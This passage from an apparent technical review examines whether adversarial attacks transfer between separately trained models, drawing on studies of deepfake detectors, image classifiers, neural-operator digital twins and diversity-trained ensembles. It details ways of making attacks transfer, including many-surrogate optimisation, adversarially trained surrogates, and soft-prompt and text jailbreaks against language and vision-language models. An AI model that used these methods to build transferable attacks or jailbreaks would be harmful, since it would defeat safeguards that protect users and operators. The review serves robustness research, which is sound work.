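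On this account, training channels on separate datasets doesn't make them independent, because every large sample from the same source contains the same fragile features. BMW's independent datasets should reduce errors caused by chance in sampling, but they would not remove features that all the datasets contain. BMW's channels also use different sensors, though. Shared features are hard to avoid, since a channel that ignores useful patterns loses some accuracy.

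Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new model learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the sharp division between fragile and robust features, arguing that both rely on the same underlying patterns. If so, it would be harder to build a channel that uses only one kind.

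### Interference between features that share neurons

A newer theory is based on superposition, in which networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons by storing each feature as a direction across many neurons, with directions that overlap slightly. Because of this overlap, activating one feature also slightly activates others, an effect called interference.

On ordinary images, only a few features are active, so the interference stays small. Suppose a hundred features each overlap with "pedestrian" by 0.1. If three of them are fully active, they shift the pedestrian signal by at most 0.3. An attacker who activates all hundred by 0.1 each, with signs chosen so that the shifts add up, shifts it by 1.0.

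Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, makes networks vulnerable to attack. In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 neurons, more superposition generally made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and an indirect measure showed less superposition in more robust versions. They think superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but they cannot yet vary it directly in a real model.

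In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to transfer. Features that often occur together in the data constrain how a network can arrange its overlapping directions. Networks trained on similar data therefore arrive at similar arrangements, and the same combination of small changes works against all of them. In their synthetic networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements in different models became more alike. In image classifiers with an artificially narrow final layer, narrowing it further made attacks transfer better between models trained from different random seeds, presumably because fewer arrangements were possible.

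The same researchers found that networks can be vulnerable without superposition. They trained networks to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The networks stored their features at right angles, so the features did not interfere, yet attacks still worked. The networks solved the task using waves of particular frequencies, which could differ between seeds, and no attacks transferred between networks with different frequencies. This is a rare case in which changing only the seed can produce channels with separate weaknesses, and it depends on the task having many equally good solutions.

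### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internals

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, ask whether internal differences between two networks protect them from transferred attacks. They write a network as f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal representation, a list of numbers computed from the input x, and w is the list of weights that turns it into an output. They then build a second network with representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The second network has different internals but gives the same output for every input, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel.

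An attack on the input adds δ to x. Because the two networks give the same output for every input, including x + δ, the attack harms both equally. An attack on the representation adds δ to φ(x) instead. It changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, and these changes usually differ.

For example, one network might compute the internal numbers (2, 5) and output the first number, while a second network computes (5, 2) and outputs the second number. Both output 2. If an attacker changes the image so that the first network computes (−1, 5), the second computes (5, −1), and both output −1. But if the attacker directly subtracts 3 from the first internal number in each network, the first network outputs −1 and the second still outputs 2.

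When Q is a random rotation, the share of the harm that transfers to the second network is again the cosine of an angle, this time between w and Qw. This share averages zero and has variance 1/H. With H = 512 internal numbers, its typical size is about 3.5%, and half the time the attack pushes the second network in the opposite direction. The chance that at least a fifth of the harm transfers is below one in ten thousand.

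Real networks trained separately do not compute identical functions, and they differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the proof means that engineers cannot use large differences between two channels' weights or internal representations as evidence of redundancy, because those differences do not indicate whether the same image fools both.

The experimental test used ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, differing only in their random seed. Each attack used a single change, made either to the images or at one of several internal layers, to make networks assign 20 images from one class to one chosen wrong class. The change was optimised against one, three, five or seven source networks. Image attacks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other networks. Internal attacks were just as successful as image attacks on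 the source networks but mostly failed on the others, though changes at the first layer occasionally transferred. Allowing larger changes strengthened the attacks on the source networks without improving transfer.

The test used few images, one architecture and large budgets, but its result is consistent with the high error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve-network ensemble. Networks trained from different seeds seem to have nearly the same weaknesses, even though their internals differ greatly.

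The language-model tests followed the same plan. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Earlier researchers had found text jailbreaks that transfer from open models to commercial ones. Gupta and colleagues instead optimised soft prompts, lists of 80 numerical vectors fed directly into the model rather than written as text. Across eight models, soft prompts that worked on one almost never worked on another.

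Soft prompts did transfer consistently between models with shared ancestry. The researchers fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 related models. The cosine similarity between the internal representations of any two averaged above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. An engineer who builds two channels by fine-tuning the same base model should therefore expect them to share weaknesses to attacks on both their inputs and their internal representations.

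Finally, they tested 16 vision-language models, which accept both images and text. They optimised text jailbreaks against two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success on a single attack ranged from 0 to 100%, and was generally higher when the models shared a language component. The choice of vision component made little difference.

Other researchers had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between such models. Gupta's team attributes this to the adapter that converts image data into a form the language component can use, because each model's adapter does so differently. When they placed the attack just after the adapter, it transferred. But images are also inputs, so the original rule, taken literally, would predict that image jailbreaks transfer. The explanation works only if images count as a kind of internal signal in these models, and the theory doesn't settle in advance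 whether they do.

### Attacks built on several surrogates

An attacker with no copy of the target can use several surrogate models at once. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat this as a sampling problem. The attacker wants an image with a high average loss across all the models someone might train for the task. Nobody can compute that average, so the attacker maximises the average over the surrogates. The transferability error is the gap between the highest possible average loss across all the possible models and the average loss of the image the attacker finds.

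The attacker searches for an image with a high value of the difficulty function θ(x). Suppose the search finds an image that 90% of the models in a population get wrong. If an engineer picks five channels independently from that population, all five fail on the image with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The attacker doesn't need to know which five the engineer chose.

When the loss is the squared error, the theory divides the average loss exactly into two parts:

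average loss = loss of the average prediction + variance of the predictions

The paper splits transferability error into two parts, vulnerability and diversity, and raising either reduces the error. A separate upper bound on the error is tighter when the surrogate models are more numerous, less dependent on each other and simpler. So the diversity that engineers add to protect a system also helps attackers prepare against it.

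To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on three image datasets and used them as surrogates to attack a ResNet-18. Using more surrogates in an attack, up to 18, raised the success rate. The variance term was about a tenth of the loss in one set of tests and about a hundredth in another, so nearly all of the gain came from finding images that fooled the average model. In the experiment on ten seeds, however, adding surrogates made no apparent difference, likely because networks that differ only in seed are so alike that one represents the rest.

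### What each theory predicts

The table lists the predictions for attacks on the input when the target differs from the surrogate in one respect. Some entries are inferences, particularly those for sensors, because none of these papers tested two physical sensors.

| Theory | New seed | New architecture | New sample of similar data | Different sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | Transfers, less well from unstable surrogates | Depends on the measured angle | Transfers, best from simple surrogates | No direct transfer |
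| Shared subspaces | Transfers | Transfers less as the overlap shrinks | Transfers | Only from a surrogate that takes both inputs |
| Fragile features | Transfers | Transfers if the new architecture learns the same features | Transfers | Little, if the two kinds of data hold different features |
| Superposition | Transfers if the data fix the arrangement of features | Transfers if the arrangements are similar | Transfers if the same features occur together | Little, if the arrangements differ |
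| Same function, different internals | Transfers | Transfers if the outputs are alike | Transfers | No prediction |
| Several surrogates | Transfers | Transfers if the surrogates represent it | Transfers | No prediction unless the surrogates include it |

The theories mostly imply that a new seed or another sample of similar data does little to prevent transfer, but they differ more on whether a new architecture helps. If fragile features in the data are the main cause, any accurate model is vulnerable to much the same attacks. If the model's internal arrangement or the shape of its loss matters more, a new architecture could help substantially. The evidence is mixed. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found much stronger transfer within the ResNet family than to other architectures, in line with the small overlap between convolutional networks. But *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends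 Computational Paradigms* (2026) found that image classifiers built on hand-designed features had no protection against attacks made on neural networks.

Adversarially trained surrogates provide a sharper test of these theories. If attacks transfer because models share fragile features or interference, adversarial training should make a model a worse surrogate, since it reduces both. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared surrogates across 36 architectures and found instead that attacks from adversarially trained models transferred significantly better. Demontis and colleagues' account explains this more easily, because such models tend to have smoother losses, and attacks from smooth surrogates transfer well. Publishing a robust model may therefore give attackers a better tool against the other models in a redundant system.

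Changing the sensor looks like the most promising option in the table, but the prediction covers only attacks that alter one sensor's data. A camera and a lidar share no input numbers, so a change to the camera's pixels cannot alter the lidar's data. An attacker who changes the shape of an object on the road alters both inputs at once. Transfer then depends on the angle between the two channels' gradients with respect to the object's shape, and separate sensors do not guarantee that this angle is large.

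## Transfer measured between separately trained models

To measure transfer, researchers take a set of trained models, attack each one with full access to its parameters, and run the attacked images through all the others. The results fill a table with a row for each source, the model on which the attacker prepared the images, and a column for each target, the model that then has to classify them. Here is such a table for three detectors, with invented attack success rates:

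| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | 5% |
| B | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| C | 5% | 20% | 100% |

The diagonal shows the white-box attacks, which are a useful check because an attack that fails on its own source model reveals little about transfer. The other cells measure transfer. If a system combines A and B and the attacker has a copy of A, the 40% in row A is the chance that B also fails on an image that fools A. In the diversity argument, A's failure rate should be multiplied by this 40% instead of B's ordinary failure rate.

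Adversarial examples can transfer better from model A to model B than from B to A. In the linear approximation, the damage depends on the angle between the two models' gradients, which is the same in both directions, and on the length of the target's gradient, which depends on which model is attacked. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports this asymmetry for models that compare images of one area taken at different times and label what changed. Its highest transfer rate was 26.59%, from CPGNet to BGSNet, and the reverse rate was 12.76%. A designer who doesn't know which channel an attacker will get access to should plan for the higher rate.

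The table also doesn't show which images each attack fools. In the example, attacks from A fool B on 40% of images and attacks from C fool B on 20%. An attacker with both sources could fool B on anywhere from 40% of images, if the second group lies inside the first, to 60%, if the groups don't overlap. Similarly, an attacker who has only C fools A on 5% of images and B on 20%, so the share of images for which one altered version fools both could be anything from zero to 5%.

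### Sixty deepfake detectors

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) has the most carefully controlled table. A deepfake detector labels an image of a face as authentic or manipulated, and the attacker wants a manipulated image to pass as authentic. This resembles hiding an obstacle from a vehicle, since in both cases the attacker needs the detector to miss something.

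The researchers built 60 detectors by combining six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. A backbone is the main body of a network, which turns the image into features. Three backbones were convolutional and three were transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to each other. Pretraining is earlier training on another task, here either recognising everyday objects in ImageNet photos or recognising faces. Each training set contained swapped faces, faces made to copy someone else's expressions, fully generated faces, edited faces, or all four types.

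Each detector served as the source for two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, on the same 2,000 manipulated images, with a max-norm budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard package that combines several methods. CW-EOT searches for a change that still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or covered in noise. Both attacks fooled the source detector more than 99.7% of the time on average, so weak attacks cannot explain low transfer. Each attack produced results for 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors.

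Pairs that share a backbone may also differ from the rest in pretraining or data, so simply averaging them would be misleading. To isolate the backbone, Mamede and her co-authors fixed the pretraining and training data of both source and target, compared pairs that shared a backbone with pairs that did not, and averaged the differences over all such groups. They treated the other factors the same way. The table gives the increase in attack success rate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

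| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Architecture family, but not exact backbone | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

Every kind of similarity helps the attacker, but the ranking depends on the attack. With AutoAttack, changing the backbone reduces transfer the most, and changing the training data hardly matters. With CW-EOT, sharing data helps the attacker more than sharing a backbone. Since the attacker chooses the attack, an engineer has to plan for the larger number in each row. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone makes two detectors similarly sensitive to small changes in each image, while shared data leads different architectures to learn the same fragile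 cues. This is a guess, since they did not measure gradients or internal features.

The researchers also checked whether adversarial examples transfer better from some groups of models than from others. They compared transformers with convolutional networks, face-recognition pretraining with ImageNet pretraining, and detectors trained on all four types with detectors trained on one. They found no significant difference between the two directions in any of these comparisons. Transfer between two individual models can still be stronger in one direction, but a designer cannot predict which direction from the type of model.

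The training-data row probably understates how much completely separate data would reduce transfer, because all 60 detectors learned from the same authentic images and their training data differed only in the manipulated ones. The detectors were also fairly weak outside their speciality. Their AUC, the chance of ranking a random manipulated image above a random authentic one, averaged 75.3% on the mix of all four types, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the attacked images may therefore have been close to the decision threshold already, which would make transfer easier than it would be between strong detectors.

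The researchers also trained each configuration only once, with the same seed, so the study has no estimate of how much the results would vary between training runs. The main effects remained when they left out each backbone and training set in turn, so the general pattern does not depend on any one of them.

### Choosing the best source for each image

The attack success rate, averaged over all source detectors other than the target, was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. On these figures a second channel looks valuable, because an attacker who tries once, without knowing which source suits the target, usually fails.

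Mamede and colleagues then counted an image as a success if any of its 118 versions got past the target. These versions came from running two attacks on each of the 59 other detectors. The mean success rate rose to 96.37%, and it was at least 63% for every target.

Low individual success rates can produce this jump. If each of 59 AutoAttack sources fooled a target on a random 7.21% of images, at least one would succeed on about 99% of images. The measured rate was 91.90% for AutoAttack alone, so different sources must fool largely different images, which the averages don't show.

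They also ran a stricter test that excluded every source that shared the target's backbone and every source whose training data included the target's full set of manipulated images. That left 60 versions of each image for a target trained on one type of manipulation, and 80 for a target trained on all four. AutoAttack alone succeeded on 29.71% of images, CW-EOT alone on 62.59%, and the best choice between them on 64.48%.

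This last figure is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve by picking one version from this collection, because the choice uses the target's responses. An attacker who had to submit a single version without learning how the target responded to the others would do much worse. One who could submit all 60 or 80 versions and watch for one to pass would reach the bound. A website that checks uploads might allow that, but a car on the road offers fewer chances to retry.

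It isn't an upper bound on attacks in general, because an attacker could train more sources, use a larger budget or optimise one image against many sources at once. However, half of the sources eligible under the strict test still shared the target's pretraining, so the results do not show how well the best choice would work against a target that differed from every source in backbone, data and pretraining.

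### Attacks built on many surrogates at once

Instead of preparing dozens of versions, an attacker can optimise a single image against several surrogates together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how success grows with the number of surrogates. They collected 64 public image classifiers of many designs, drew random groups of 1 to 64, and attacked models outside the collection. The goal was a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer, such as "ship" or "deer". With a budget of 8/255, the success rate followed

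success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, α depends on the target's architecture, and C depends on the wrong answer chosen and other settings. Each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points. If going from one surrogate to two adds five points, going from 32 to 64 also adds five. This can't continue forever, because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

The result matters for voting systems because an attacker who wants to win a majority vote, or get past a rule that rejects disagreement, needs several channels to give the same wrong answer, which is what a targeted attack aims for. Untargeted attacks, which only need to cause errors, succeeded so easily that Liu and colleagues had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to see any trend before success reached 100%.

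Adding surrogates also raised attack success against defended models, by more than 20% on adversarially trained models and by more than 30% on DiffPure, which tries to clean an image before classifying it.

Simply averaging the gradients of many surrogate models stalled the attack because the gradients increasingly cancelled out. Methods that look for directions common to the surrogates avoided this. The extra computation is manageable. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes a selective method that reached an average success rate of 44.4% over eight targets in 3.1 minutes, compared with 45.2% in 5.4 minutes for the ordinary combined attack.

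The scaling experiment used only 100 images, and results for small groups varied a lot depending on which models were drawn. All the surrogates and targets were also trained on ImageNet, so the targets were more familiar than a company's private model would be. Even so, the trend agrees with the theory in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, which links better transfer to using more surrogates that are less alike. A system with two or three diverse channels may therefore face an attack prepared on dozens of models that are at least as diverse.

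### Adversarially trained surrogates

Transfer depends on which surrogates are used as well as how many. *Defense That Attacks* measured transfer from four small architectures (three convolutional and one transformer) to eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The attack perturbed 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255.

The table shows accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer. It averages the results for individual model pairs by architecture family. Without an attack, the ordinary targets averaged about 78% accuracy and the adversarially trained ones about 64%.

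| Source and target | Ordinary source, ordinary target | Adversarially trained source, ordinary target | Ordinary source, adversarially trained target | Both adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 27.3% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional to transformer | 52.4% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 19.3% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 41.1% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 23.8% |
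| Transformer to transformer | 33.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 6.9% |
| All pairs | 32.9% | 26.6% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

An adversarially trained target looks robust against ordinary surrogates, keeping about three quarters of its accuracy, but it keeps only about a fifth when the surrogate is adversarially trained too. Adversarially trained surrogates did more damage than ordinary ones except when both models were transformers and the target was ordinarily trained. Attacks are weaker, but still work, when one model is a convolutional network and the other is a transformer.

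An ordinary surrogate can also be the better choice when its architecture is closely related to the target's. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 from 74.8% to 8.5%, while those made on the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 cut it only to 12.0%. An adversarially trained surrogate is still safer for an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture, since they can't be sure of choosing a closely related model.

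The paper attributes the effect to what the models learn. For a photograph of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Changes that disrupt those body parts would harm most models, whereas changes to texture would harm only models that use the same texture.

The attack budget was eight times the 2/255 used in adversarial training, so these targets faced much larger changes than they were trained on. The comparison between surrogates is still fair because they all had the same budget. Adversarial training remains a sensible way to strengthen a single channel, but applying it to every channel may give them a shared weakness that an attacker can find with one public model.

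### A case where attacks rarely transferred

The strongest evidence for diversity comes from outside image recognition. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, studied networks that stand in for slow physical simulations of a heat exchanger, of a kind relevant to advanced nuclear reactors. Each network takes 102 inputs (the coolant's inlet velocity and temperature, and 100 values of heat flux along a wall) and predicts the pressure and velocity of the flow at 3,977 points.

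The researchers trained four designs (MIMONet, NOMAD, POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet) to similar accuracy, with errors of 1.3% to 1.5%. The attacker changes a few inputs, as someone tampering with sensor readings might, and keeps each new value within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data. An attack counts as successful if the predicted field moves by more than 30%. The attacker searches for these changes using only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

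When they tried attacks that changed one input against the other designs, success ranged from 2% to 36%. They conclude that an ensemble of different architectures "would provide natural robustness", because an input made for one design is unlikely to fool the rest. They did not build or attack such an ensemble, and they describe developing and testing defences as ongoing work. Their full results, with the source in the first column, allow a partial test of the idea:

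| Source | Success on the source itself | Success on the other designs |
|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 12.5% | NOMAD 12.5%, POD-DeepONet 25.0%, S-DeepONet 25.0% |
| NOMAD | 9.1% | MIMONet 9.1%, POD-DeepONet 18.2%, S-DeepONet 36.4% |
| POD-DeepONet | 11.8% | MIMONet 5.9%, NOMAD 5.9%, S-DeepONet 11.8% |
| S-DeepONet | 83.0% | MIMONet 2.1%, NOMAD 4.3%, POD-DeepONet 6.4% |

For three of the four source models, only 9% to 13% of attacks reached the 30% threshold on the source itself. Low success rates for those attacks on other models are therefore weak evidence that the designs have different weaknesses. Attacks made on NOMAD succeeded four times as often on S-DeepONet as on NOMAD itself.

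The samples were also small. The researchers used 50 test cases and kept only the successful attacks, and the percentages match fractions with denominators of 8, 11, 17 and 47. If those are the actual counts, the 25% transfer rate from MIMONet to POD-DeepONet is two attacks out of eight.

Only the S-DeepONet row supports the claim. The attacks in that row worked on S-DeepONet 83% of the time and on the other models 2% to 6% of the time, apparently out of 47 attacks. S-DeepONet has an unusual weakness: it reads the heat flux values in sequence, and the last few have an outsized effect. Averaging its prediction with those of the other three models would dampen an attack on that weakness. If S-DeepONet's prediction moved by 60% and the others did not change, the average of the four would move by about 15%.

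But the four designs also share a weak point. Among successful single-input attacks, every one against MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature, as did 79% of those against S-DeepONet. Roy and colleagues call these two inputs a universal target and recommend protecting their sensors first. An ensemble whose members all receive the same two readings still has this weak point.

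The study measures damage by comparing a model's prediction after tampering with its prediction before. A perfect simulation would also predict a different flow if given a false inlet velocity. Part of the measured damage is therefore the right answer to a wrong input, and more accurate models will agree on it more closely. The paper also proves that a network that accurately imitates a physical system must inherit that system's sensitivities, so four accurate networks imitating the same heat exchanger should share them.

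An attacker could also search for an input that moves all four predictions together. The study doesn't test this joint attack or measure transfer for attacks that change three or more inputs, which succeeded against S-DeepONet at least 94% of the time. The inference about ensembles therefore applies only to weaknesses specific to one design, not to false readings that all the designs receive. Separate sensors for velocity and temperature would protect against false readings better than a fifth architecture.

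### What each kind of difference buys

Training a network with a new random seed gives very little protection against transferred attacks. In the experiment with ten networks that differed only in seed, attacks on images worked nearly as well on networks the attacker had not used. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, found the same for a network that identifies file types. Attacks prepared on a network with a different seed still transferred, and using more such networks as surrogates made them nearly as strong as a direct attack.

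Changing the training settings while keeping the architecture does not help much more. In the CIFAR-10 test in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, the attack made one ResNet fail on 2,336 of 9,085 images. Four other ResNets, trained with different settings, failed on 82% to 91% of those 2,336 images. Four vision transformers failed on 73% to 81%, so even a large change of architecture lowered the rate by only about ten points.

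Using a different architecture helped more for a system that checks whether its models agree. When the source and a ResNet target both failed, they gave different wrong labels 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 54% to 57% for the transformers. Combined with the transfer rates, these figures mean that a ResNet repeated the source's exact mistake on 43% to 55% of the source's failures, and a transformer on 33% to 35%. A system that rejects inputs on which its models disagree would catch the rest, but it would have to hand over to a driver or stop each time.

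The results come from a single source model trained to resist the attack, and it still got 74% of the attacked images right. The other models, which the attack had never used, got only 42% to 57% right. This is another sign that robust models make dangerous surrogates, and it may explain why transfer was so much higher than among the deepfake detectors.

Among those detectors, using a different backbone gave 13 to 22 points of protection. Most of that came simply from using a different network, since choosing one from the other architecture family added only 4 to 7 points. Using different training data gave 3 to 19 points, depending on the attack.

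Different pretraining added 9 to 21 points of protection, and engineers may overlook this difference most easily. Two teams can choose their own architectures and collect their own data, yet start from the same public pretrained network, which attackers can also download. However, pretraining on faces made the detectors weaker on ordinary images. Their average AUC on the mixed test was 68.8%, compared with 81.7% for detectors pretrained on ImageNet.

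Suppose an attacker has a copy of one deepfake detector and wants at least one manipulated image to get past both it and a second detector. Under CW-EOT, transfer averaged about 30% between detectors with the same pretraining, so the attacker would need about three images on average. Between detectors with different pretraining, transfer averaged about 9%, so the attacker would need about eleven.

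## Ensembles trained to be diverse, retested with stronger attacks

Choosing channels with different architectures or training data does not ensure that their weaknesses differ. From 2019 on, researchers tried to make the weaknesses differ by training several networks together with a loss term that penalised the networks for resembling each other in some way. The ensemble usually averages the networks' scores.

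An ensemble trained to be diverse can resist adversarial images made on outside surrogate models and still be fooled by an attack on all its members at once, as with the two perpendicular linear classifiers.

### Three ways to force a difference

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted the networks to agree on the right answer and disagree about the wrong ones. Suppose three networks each give a photograph of a dog a score of 0.7 for "dog". Ideally, one spreads its remaining 0.3 over car, frog and ship, another over plane, truck and cat, and the last over bird, deer and horse. An attacker who pushes the image toward "frog" would then have a head start in only one network. The training loss is

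loss = Σₖ CEₖ − α · H − β · log(ED)

CEₖ is the ordinary training error of network k, and α and β are weights. H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is larger when the probability is spread more evenly. ED is the ensemble diversity. To compute it, one drops the correct class, scales each network's remaining scores to a vector of length 1, and takes the squared volume that these vectors span. For two networks whose vectors have cosine *c*, ED = 1 − c², so it is 1 when their remaining scores fall on different classes and 0 when the vectors are identical.

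With three small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images. Under a white-box attack limited to max-norm changes of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255, Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. However, the penalty acts on the scores for unaltered training images and doesn't directly limit how those scores change when an attacker alters the image.

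Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, targeted that movement by penalising aligned gradients:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b))

Here gₐ is the gradient of network a's loss with respect to the image, and the sum runs over all pairs of networks. The exponentials give the most weight to the most closely aligned pair. The researchers claimed protection only against transferred attacks. Their attacker knew the target's architecture and training data and trained five surrogates. Under the most damaging of five attacks with a budget of 0.03, an ordinary ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks kept 8.6% accuracy and the diverse one kept 50.0%. The diverse ensemble was less accurate on ordinary images, at 84.0% against 88.9%, and at three times the budget it kept only 11.7%.

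Verma and Swami, also in 2019, borrowed from communications engineering, where an error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it after a few bits flip. Their ensemble assigns each class a codeword of zeros and ones, and each network learns to predict one bit. One network might learn to answer 1 for cats, ships and frogs and 0 for everything else. The ensemble picks the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' outputs. If every two codewords differ in at least five places, the ensemble still picks the right class when any two networks get their bits wrong. The different tasks were meant to keep attacks from transferring between networks. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

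Like Byzantine voting, this works only up to a fixed number of errors, and the attacker's budget does not limit how many networks fail.

### The 2020 retests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested thirteen published defences, three of them ensembles. All thirteen were much weaker against adaptive attacks than their designers had reported. The ensemble results fit He and colleagues' 2017 conclusion that combining weak defences does not make a strong one.

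Breaking Pang's ensemble took little more than patience. The original attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could only just reach the edge of the budget if it never changed direction. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the search one change at a time:

| Attack on Pang's ensemble | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
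| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three tries per image | 7% |
| A different method on the images that remained | 5% |
| A few repeats of that method | 0% |

This attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already gets wrong, then works back toward the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. Pang's team had also tried many attacks, but three of them (BIM, PGD and MIM) are nearly the same, so when one fails the others probably fail too.

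Two of the published results already looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble seemed to beat a state-of-the-art adversarially trained network, 30.4% to 27.8%. BIM also did more damage than PGD, although the two attacks differ only in that PGD starts from a random point within the budget. Running the attacks for too few steps would explain BIM's advantage, because a pixel that PGD starts on the wrong side of its allowed range can't reach the other side in time.

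The error-correcting ensemble's implementation squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the attack then took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the ensemble seemed robust because these steps were numerically unstable and left the attack without a usable gradient. The published results again contained a clue, because the ensemble still classified nearly 40% of images correctly at a budget of 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every image the same mid-grey, so no classifier could be that accurate on ten classes against a working attack.

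Removing the squeezing step and the first logarithm, and switching to a more stable loss, reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starts, reduced it to below 5%.

The third ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. Gradient methods have trouble with a vote because it jumps from one answer to another instead of changing gradually. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the average of the three networks' scores, and after 100 steps at a perturbation budget of 0.031, the vote's accuracy was 1.5%. So an attacker does not always need to model the voting rule exactly.

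These results show that the ensembles did well in their designers' tests because the attacks were weak. They do not show that diversity is worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques may improve robustness.

### Training networks on each other's weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, blamed the earlier failures on penalties that did not correspond to the weaknesses attackers use. They built on the idea that networks share attacks because they learn the same fragile features, and tried to give each network different ones. One round of training works like this:

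1. Take two training images, say a dog and a ship.
2. Alter the ship slightly until network A's internal features for it match its features for the dog. People still see a ship, but A sees a dog.
3. Train the other networks to label the altered image "ship".
4. Repeat with each network in A's place.

The other networks learn not to rely on the fragile features that network A uses, but they can still rely on different ones, which keeps their accuracy high. In adversarial training, each network learns to resist attacks on itself, so it has to give up fragile features generally. Training three networks took 10.5 hours with DVERGE, 11.5 hours with adversarial training and one hour with ordinary training.

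Yang and colleagues then measured transfer between the members of each three-network ensemble, at a budget of 0.03. With Pang's penalty, 60% to 70% of attacks transferred. With the gradient penalty, more than 80% transferred between two of the three networks. With DVERGE, only 3% to 6% transferred.

But when they optimised an attack against all three DVERGE networks together, at the same budget, the ensemble's accuracy was 2.2%. Low transfer between the members did not stop a joint attack. Because the ensemble averages its members' scores, the attack may have succeeded without fooling all three, and the experiment doesn't measure how much harder fooling all three would have been.

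Attacks can also transfer often between two networks in an ensemble whose average transfer rate is low. In one five-network DVERGE ensemble, trained with larger alterations, 79% of attacks on the second network fooled the fourth, and 48% of attacks on the fourth fooled the second.

### Outside surrogates and attacks on the whole ensemble

The DVERGE experiments also compare attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The table shows the accuracy of eight-network ensembles on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03.

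| Training method | No attack | Ordinary surrogates | Surrogates trained by the same method | Attack on the ensemble itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pang's penalty | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | not reported | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | not reported | 40.8% |

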